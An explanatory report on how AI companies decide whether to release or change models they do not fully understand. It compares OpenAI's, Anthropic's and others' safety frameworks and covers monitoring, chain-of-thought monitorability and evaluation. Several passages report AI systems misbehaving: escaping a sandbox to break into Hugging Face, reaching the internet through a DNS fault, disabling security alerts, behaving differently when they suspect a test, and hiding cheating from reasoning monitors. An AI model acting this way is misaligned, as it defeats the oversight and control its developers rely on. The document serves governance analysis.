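# How AI developers decide whether to release or change systems they do not fully understand

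## What a go or no-go decision is, and what is not understood when it is made

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra, along with a *Safety overview* (2026). According to the overview, the model kept within its authorised limits better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor, because it had more control over the written reasoning that the company's monitors read.

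That was a go or no-go decision, in which a developer lets a system pass to its next stage, holds it back, or lets it pass with conditions. A few weeks later OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Developers make such decisions several times in the life of one model. Some have set up release gates, which a system may not pass until someone has reviewed stated evidence and a named person or body has approved.

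Engineers in other fields have used gates for decades, mostly on the assumption that somebody can explain how the machine works. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model works. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed". He calls the company's large training runs experiments and says their results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

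### The stages, and what a company can take back at each

Developers first pretrain a model, using a program that processes a huge amount of text and code and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. The company can still reverse almost everything at this stage. It can stop the run, return to a saved copy or delete the model, and it loses only money and time. But it cannot know beforehand what kind of model it will get. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki calls pretraining a "less interpretable process" than the techniques that developers build on top of it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he also stresses that nobody could easily have foreseen at what level of predictive accuracy particular abilities would appear.

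The model then goes through further training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that turn out well. At this stage the model runs code and uses tools, so it can affect the outside world before anyone has put it to use. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that the company can now use to stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The switch cannot recall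 anything the model has already sent out.

Internal deployment means that the company's own staff use the model, before or without any public release. At OpenAI this widens the model's reach, though it may sound cautious, because staff can give the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack, code and internal infrastructure. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* describes how OpenAI paused one such model in July 2026, after it had repeatedly looked for ways around its restrictions, and later resumed limited use. OpenAI could therefore withdraw a model from internal use, but a pause could not undo what happened the same month, when OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and into a database of another company, Hugging Face. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher,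 compared this to a plane on a test flight falling on people who were not passengers. Transformer also describes a slower kind of damage. Models in internal use increasingly write the code for their successors, and a flaw introduced that way could outlast the model that caused it.

With limited access, only selected customers get the model at first. This becomes a staged release if the company widens access as evidence comes in. A general release opens the model to everyone. The company can still cut off access as long as the model runs on its own computers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI has systems to take down public deployments. But customers may already have built products on the model, so the reasons against withdrawing it are as much commercial as technical. If the company instead publishes the weights, it cannot get them back once others have downloaded them.

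Developers continue to make go or no-go decisions after release. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI notes that it can now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". Each of these changes needs its own decision, though it may look like maintenance. If a change turns out to be bad, the company can roll back to an earlier version, provided it kept one and somebody noticed the problem. A rollback doesn't undo the effects of advice people took or code they accepted in the meantime.

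### Who decides, and how much they know

The proposal to move a system forward usually comes from the people who built it or want to sell it. A review body examines the evidence and makes a recommendation. The deciding authority is the person or body whose approval is both required and enough. Someone who holds only a veto can stop a system but cannot move it forward. The deciding authority also accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safeguards. If a company has not settled who accepts that risk, it may learn only after an accident that everyone thought it was someone else.

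Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The advisers who have studied the evidence most closely therefore cannot stop a launch by themselves.

A deciding authority usually knows less about the system than the staff who report to it, partly because one executive cannot read everything a department reads, and partly because findings are summarised as they are passed up. For example, before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its programming tool, and reported roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for the previous model. An executive who reads only that result learns something useful, but not what the remaining cases looked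 like, what the monitor may have missed, or whether an engineer thought the comparison unfair. Staff choose what to leave out at each step, and the executive can't tell from the summary what they omitted.

One exception is Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training models on human judgements and sits on the board committee that governs safety at OpenAI (introduction to Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). A member like that knows which questions to ask but still depends on staff for the answers, and the staff's knowledge is limited too. Pachocki writes that it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable the systems are.

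### Which parts people wrote

A product like ChatGPT consists of a trained model and many other components, and people understand some of these parts much better than others.

Engineers design the structure of the network. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, describes that structure in detail, including the 64 "query heads" in each layer (units that relate one piece of text to another) and the vocabulary of 201,088 text fragments. A reader cannot tell from this description what the model will do with a given request, because that depends on the weights, which nobody wrote. Anyone with access to the weights can print them out, but reading them does not explain what the model does.

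Further training mixes the two. People write down how the model should behave, and a grader, usually another AI, scores the model's actions against that text. People can inspect the text but not what the model has learned from the scoring, because that is stored in the weights. In Pachocki's example from the Hugging Face break-in, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

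The system prompt, text that the developer places before the user's conversation, is in plain language. But its effect depends on the model's weights, so reading it doesn't fully show how the model will behave. The same is true of what users type. One OpenAI agent was told not to send Slack messages, took this to cover the monitoring system's notifications, and disabled security alerts.

Tools consist of ordinary software and the permissions and barriers that limit what a model can reach. People can check every line, but they may still miss faults. The opening to the internet in September was in this part of the system.

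Filters, which block certain requests and answers, can be simple lists of forbidden terms, but many are classifiers, smaller models that have learned from examples. Monitoring also combines learned detectors with rules written by people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a setup in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every fragment of output and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the written rule is that they should pause the activity. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before release, describes having one advanced AI watch another as typical. A developer who answers doubts about a model by pointing to its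 monitor is therefore partly relying on a second model that nobody can explain either.

Developers can at least test a monitor. OpenAI replayed the record of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and knew what it was looking for.

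### Knowing how a model behaved, and knowing why

Nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, so developers test it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes them as testing a model much as one would test a person, by giving it a task and seeing what happens. The results show how the model behaved under test conditions, but a release decision concerns other conditions. To be confident that the results apply there, developers would need to know why the model behaved as it did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that exhaustive testing is impossible and describes the company's tests as proxies.

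Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly matching episodes of real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test attempts, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were under evaluation, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent in real use. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8 percent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

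The matching was approximate, and there were only six models. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still of some use for comparing models. But they greatly overstated how often a model would misbehave after release, and no one could have told from the scores alone whether they were overestimates or underestimates.

### Looking inside

Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a network, and success would help explain why a model behaves as it does, not only how. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that it might succeed before models reach an overwhelming level of power. Progress since then has been uneven. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a commentator's history of the field, describes how methods that had worked on artificially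 simple models failed on real ones, and how different teams mapped the same model and got different results. An internal feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Pachocki, writing from inside OpenAI, likewise says that researchers can discover small mechanisms, much as neuroscientists do, but cannot fully describe how the whole network works.

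Interpretability research continues, and OpenAI already uses some of it in monitoring, in classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A classifier can flag a suspicious pattern, though, without anyone knowing what produced it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs.

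### Reading the model's written reasoning

Developers have relied more on a simpler method, which is to have a person or another model read the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many current models write out before they answer. Pachocki calls this OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. The idea is that if graders reward only the outcome, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) recommended the method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* but warned that it might be fragile.

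OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March 2026 that models were poor at deliberately shaping their written reasoning, and so presumably poor at disguising it. But by September, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes: the reasoning increasingly blends with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages; models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning; and they can do more without writing anything down.

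Later statements support this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) concludes from two admittedly imperfect measures that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. The system card (a developer's published report on tests, risks and safeguards) for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), based on AISI's own pre-release testing, that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

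Google tested the effect of putting pressure on a model's reasoning during training, in a small run unconnected to any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces a passage on the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. At first the model failed to mention 11.2 percent of the times it cheated its grader, and by the end of training that share had risen to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

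The written reasoning may also never have been a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reviews the evidence. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave models hints to test questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the times it used it. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have objected that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, so this measure overstates the unfaithfulness. An AISI experiment is harder to dismiss. A model acting as monitor missed 19 percent of another model's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's account of the experiment gives neither the number of cases nor the reason, and other researchers have found settings in which reading the reasoning helps.

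OpenAI notes that most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in code. So the method still catches things in late 2026, but its developers no longer claim they can count on it for the next generation of models.

### What a release gate could guarantee

Under these conditions, a go or no-go decision cannot guarantee that a system is safe, because nobody making it knows enough. It could still guarantee four smaller things.

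1. Staff gathered the evidence. They ran the tests that the rules call for, on the version that is about to move forward, and had time to finish.
2. The decider saw it, including the results that spoke against going ahead and the doubts of the people who ran the tests.
3. Someone was able to say no. At least one person had both the knowledge to object and the power to make the objection count.
4. The company can reverse the step. For a model on its own computers that means a way back to an earlier version that staff have actually tried out. For published weights there is no way back, and the company gets to decide only once.

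## Who may decide, under the developers' own written rules

A person at an AI company can stop a release only if the company has given that person the power to. Most large developers set out who has this power in a frontier safety framework, a published set of rules on which safeguards a model's capabilities require and who decides whether those safeguards are good enough. Under these rules, the company must guard a model more closely once it reaches a capability threshold, which is a specified dangerous ability such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon.

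METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that many had much the same structure. Some of the similarity comes from open borrowing. OpenAI notes that it took from Meta part of its method for choosing which dangers to track, and that its two main internal reports parallel Anthropic's. The companies differ more over who makes the final decision.

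### OpenAI, from test result to decision

OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework appears to be version 2, from April 2025. Under it, OpenAI tracks whether a model can help make biological or chemical weapons, hack, or speed up AI research itself. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each capability has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

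Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is much better at hacking than its predecessor. Staff first have to establish whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as internal-only agents that are a substantial advance. It also covers changes such as publishing the weights of an existing model, and minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group, the internal review body, makes the final decision, which is one of the few it makes by itself.

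Staff then run automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker would find ways around refusals, and give it the best tools available. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group receives the scores in a Capabilities Report. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation.

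The group makes a "holistic judgment" that considers both the scores and how trustworthy the tests were. This seems sensible, because test results can badly misrepresent how a model behaves in real use, but it also means that nobody outside the group can work out from the scores what it should have concluded.

If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could occur, match each with a safeguard, give evidence that the safeguard works, and estimate the remaining risk. At the High level, a model that is good at hacking needs strong security around its weights and protection against malicious users before release. Before large-scale internal use, it also needs protection against misalignment, the possibility that the model acts against its developers' intentions. At this level, only hacking capability triggers the requirement for internal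 use; capability in biology or AI research does not.

The Safety Advisory Group now has three options. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. The group is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". For release, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI attaches no number to that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written soon after publication, describes version 2 as better organised than the original but objects that its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so that it "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because two honest reviewers could apply "sufficiently minimize" to the same report and disagree.

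The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Whoever holds that role makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks", and so can release a model that the group advised against or hold back one that it approved. The chief executive can also decide without hearing from the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

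The chief executive's side also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. OpenAI says it rotates members to bring in fresh perspectives, and that may well be the real reason. But nothing in the framework prevents a leader from getting rid of a persistent objector by letting their term run out.

The board sits above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can see how the process works, demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee reviewed the criteria and test results for o1, an early reasoning model. But the framework does not require the company to wait for the committee or ask for the board's view before a launch, when the board's power would be most useful. An objection after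 a launch may come too late, especially if the company has published the weights.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where necessary. Employees may ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The company does not promise the public that summary, so outsiders may not learn from the published reasons whether the chief executive followed the group's advice.

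### A second OpenAI framework, and a rewrite that has yet to appear

Since May 28, 2026, OpenAI has also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an explanation of how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation. The two documents set very different thresholds for harm. The risks in the newer one include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers more dangers, including harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework called persuasion until OpenAI removed it in 2025, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

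Under these rules, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. Staff must write down why they consider the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is useful because a later reader can check whether any of those conditions has occurred. OpenAI also says it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. However, the framework applies to internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it.

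On August 18, 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one, but gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewriting as already in progress. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that most of the framework dates to December 2023. OpenAI issued the first version that month, setting up the Safety Advisory Group, as AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records. Constantin's account understates the changes of April 2025, when OpenAI revised the list of dangers, dropped the two lowest risk levels and introduced the two reports.

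OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewrite by late November 2026, and it was still using the old levels that month. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company gave the top rating to a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sealed-off environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. So version 2 apparently remains in force, and OpenAI has put newer rules in separate posts.

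One of those newer rules, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious monitoring alerts, gives staff more authority than the Preparedness Framework, under which they advise and the chief executive decides. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams on call to pause the activity themselves, without first having to persuade anyone. No equivalent rule covers releases.

### Anthropic's two signatures

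Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The officer is a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8.

The chief executive and the officer receive the evidence in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers the dangers the company considered, its test results, the protections in place, the remaining risk and the reasons for thinking that the benefits justify it. Internal specialists write the draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The chief executive and the officer read the report with these criticisms attached, then decide whether it is adequate and how it affects any plans for development or deployment. Attaching the criticisms is a good idea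 because it answers, at least on paper, the worry that doubts disappear as findings move up through an organisation.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of Anthropic's directors, then receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback. Normally they only have to be informed, but both must approve the report when a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in going ahead. This is an argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already create. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, treats this approval requirement as an additional oversight commitment for special cases.

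The policy has no tie-break if the chief executive wants to proceed and the officer does not. The natural reading is that each has a veto, since approval takes both. But the policy does not specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss one, and the officer's veto would be much weaker if the chief executive could replace the officer than if the officer answered to the board.

Anthropic says it will not publish a Risk Report with every new model. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish that analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. In a later Risk Report, the company must explain how it decided to use such a model internally and whether the decision still looks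 reasonable. The officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, which may include some internal ones, but Anthropic does not define which decisions are relevant.

Outside reviewers have a limited role. Anthropic must bring one in if the Trust asks for a review, or if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The reviewer sees a nearly complete text and may publish disagreements. But Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days of handing over the report, which it does around the time the board receives its copy. The two signatories have normally decided by then. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at a report, and may require this later.

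### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

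Anthropic's policy now lists in separate columns what the company plans to do regardless of what others do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The columns differ most for AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. For the industry, the company recommends security that would stop even attackers backed by a leading state, and controls that prevent insiders, including even the chief executive, from getting around the rules on using the model. Its own plan consists of projects such as ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development that are searched by AI for problems, and regular tests of the model's behaviour. It adds that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

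The argument has some force, since one company's pause does not remove the risk from its rivals. But any developer can make it, and if all of them do, none will pause. An unconditional pledge at least gave competitors and governments a commitment to cite. Anthropic offers candour in exchange. GovAI observes that the company can use a Risk Report to signal that it considers the risk across the industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to carry on. It is hard to say whether such a signal would influence anyone.

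Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, with no consistent direction. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that the company might still pause in cases where it had not promised to. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 guaranteed access to complete Risk Reports for at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic's stated reason was that some material had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

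Anthropic also redefined the threshold for automated AI research, in April and again in July. The definition matters because several of the firmest commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, and a model counts as highly capable only once it crosses that threshold. Under the July wording, the company would not consider the threshold crossed if the overall pace of progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The chief executive and the officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on changes to the framework, and the chief executive decides.

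### What the prospectus adds

The Trust's power depends on company law as well as on the policy. Anthropic described these arrangements in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that a special class of shares will let the Trust elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on certain matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The July version of the Responsible Scaling Policy gives that committee no task of its own.

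Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. If he is right about the votes, the requirement that the Trust approve certain Risk Reports is weaker than it appears in the policy, because the founders, whose plans the Trust is checking, could override it with enough support from employees. They would have to do so visibly, which may offer some protection.

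On paper, the two companies compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Review body | Safety Advisory Group | Internal specialists and critics; outside reviewers in some cases |
| Deciding authority | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Veto | Board may reverse a decision | Either signatory, on the natural reading; board and Trust where marginal risk plays a major role |
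| Is internal deployment gated? | For High hacking capability (large-scale use) and for anything Critical | Officer approves "relevant" decisions; for some models a public analysis follows |
| Is the decision published? | Reasons for major releases, with redactions | In Risk Reports every three to six months, with redactions |

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. The February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework lists three that may have to approve the company's plan when a model comes close to a threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Before general release, the "appropriate" corporate body also has to find the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September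 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. A council makes it harder for one enthusiastic executive to push a model through, but an outsider cannot tell from the list which council will decide a given case or, therefore, whom to hold responsible.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (2025) is closer to OpenAI's. The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, decide based on a recommendation, which must argue that the model's benefits outweigh the residual risk. Under its Frontier AI Framework (2025), Meta would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, but it reserves that label for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI wrote in its Risk Management Framework (2025) that it intended to designate "risk owners" for particular dangers, which is a step towards accountability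 but does not specify who approves a release. Developers revise these documents often, partly because of new laws, so the 2025 editions are a better guide to each company's approach than to its current wording.

### Going ahead against advice, or because a rival has

The most obvious purpose of OpenAI's clause on filibusters is to prevent the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) from blocking a decision by never finishing its review. Most companies would want some such protection, but OpenAI could have achieved it with a deadline. The clause instead lets leadership "make decisions without the SAG's participation", with no requirement to give reasons, inform the board or record that the group had objected. OpenAI does document the group's own decisions and reasoning, so there is a written record up to the point where the chief executive departs from them.

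Anthropic has no equivalent clause and less need of one, because no standing committee can delay the chief executive and the officer. These two receive the internal criticism and may disregard it, but they must pass it on to the board and the Trust with their decision. At least 200 employees also see the complete report. Both disclosures make it harder to override advice quietly.

Both companies have also written rules on what they may change in response to a competitor's behaviour. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's, and provide evidence that they are stricter. This is fairly strict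 for a competitor clause. If every company followed it, though, the company with the weakest safeguards would set the level for the others, which would stay a little above it.

The same document seems to allow an easier route to weaker safeguards. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it is supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. OpenAI may intend the group to use this only as background. As written, though, the group could find weaker safeguards sufficient because similar capabilities are already available elsewhere, without invoking the competitor clause or meeting its conditions about public acknowledgement.

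Anthropic does not promise unconditionally to wait, but it lists situations in which it will. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it judges that its own efforts match or exceed theirs. If a single competitor introduces a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do at least as well, though this may not involve a delay.

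In between is the situation that most people worry about, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. It would "strongly consider" pausing, and the board and the Trust would have to approve going ahead if the main reason was that others were doing so too. Anthropic therefore lets rivals influence its plans more than OpenAI does, but involves more people in the decision when rivals are the reason for going ahead. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether or not rivals are a factor. Meta's word "uniquely" may also let rivals influence its decisions, with no special procedure, because once a competitor has released a comparable model, the next one is no longer unique.

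### Whether the chief executive should decide

There is a decent case for leaving the decision with the chief executive. Everyone knows who made it, whereas the members of a committee can each say they went along with the rest. A chief executive can also act quickly, and only someone at the top can weigh a safety measure against everything else the company might do with the same money and computers, including other safety measures. At OpenAI, the person who accepts the residual risk is also responsible for funding the safeguards. A reviewer who gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful products may refuse approval too often.

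The need for speed is a reason to let many people stop a system, but it does little to explain why one person should be able to release one without waiting for advice. Companies sometimes have to stop a model within minutes, but they rarely have to release one that quickly. OpenAI's fast-track procedure is for severe risks that develop suddenly, and the company's 30-minute rule also concerns stopping a model.

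The chief executive sees all the trade-offs but also feels the pressure from investors, customers and competitors most directly. Older industries with dangerous products deal with this by separating roles, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers do the same, with risk owners, oversight and an audit function. In ordinary risk management, a risk owner is a named manager who answers for one danger. Oversight comes from people who can challenge that manager and usually have a reporting line to the board. Auditors check whether everyone followed the rules, and they do not report to the people they are checking.

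Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic separates the roles this cleanly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer resembles a risk owner, but also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives reports that someone has broken it. To address this, Anthropic lets staff take a report to someone else and sends complaints about the officer to at least one board member. About once a year, an outside firm is to check whether the company followed its main procedures. This is a real audit function, but it does not assess whether the company's conclusions were sound.

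OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on releases. The group and the head of the safety organisation also oversee whether the company follows its Preparedness Framework, so in effect the group helps check a process in which it is the main participant. Leadership chooses the group's members. OpenAI provides for outside audits of its security controls, and for outside tests of models and safeguards when it considers such tests warranted and feasible. The framework contains no regular outside check on whether the company has followed it.

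Much of this could change with the chief executive still making the final decision. An auditor who reports to the board after a launch doesn't delay it, and a chief executive who welcomes accountability has little reason to object. It is harder to agree on whether a launch should need a second person's consent, and whether the chief executive should be able to remove that person. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring a second officer's signature, but how much this limits the chief executive depends on the officer's independence, which the policy does not specify.

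All of these rules are promises, and some are loosely worded. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, apparently with version 2 of the framework still in place. OpenAI did not strictly break its word, because it had written only that it "expected" to make the update, and the same post described stronger safeguards for the model. The framework's listed response to Critical capability is firmer, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard. Whether OpenAI did so depends on which work on Astra it stopped in August, which work it continued, and who approved that choice.

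## When a decision without full understanding can be justified

A chief executive with the authority to release a model still needs a reason to release it today rather than next month. Under a simple rule from decision theory, waiting is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents is greater than the loss from the delay. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Waiting prevents only the harm from problems that the developer would find and fix in the extra time.

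### Release now or wait

Take an invented example, with all amounts in millions of dollars. A company has finished a model and could spend four more weeks testing it. Each week of delay costs 10, counting both lost revenue and the benefits that users go without. A severe failure after release would cost 2,000, and the extra tests would catch 60 percent of such failures. If p is the chance that the model fails severely without those tests, waiting averts an expected harm of p × 0.6 × 2,000 and costs 4 × 10 = 40. The company breaks even when

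p = 40 / (0.6 × 2,000) ≈ 3.3 percent.

| Chance of severe failure | Expected cost of releasing now | Expected cost of waiting four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 40 | 56 |
| 5 percent | 100 | 80 |

The last column includes the 40 for the delay and the expected harm from failures that the tests miss. The company should release at 2 percent and wait at 5 percent. Experienced reviewers could easily disagree by that much about a model nobody fully understands, and nobody can measure which of them is right.

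The company has to choose a value for p even when it is uncertain. An executive who calls the risk unknown and releases the system anyway has in effect assumed that p is below 3.3 percent. If the company trusts two reviewers equally, and one puts p at 1 percent and the other at 9 percent, it should act on the average of 5 percent and wait, even though the first reviewer would release.

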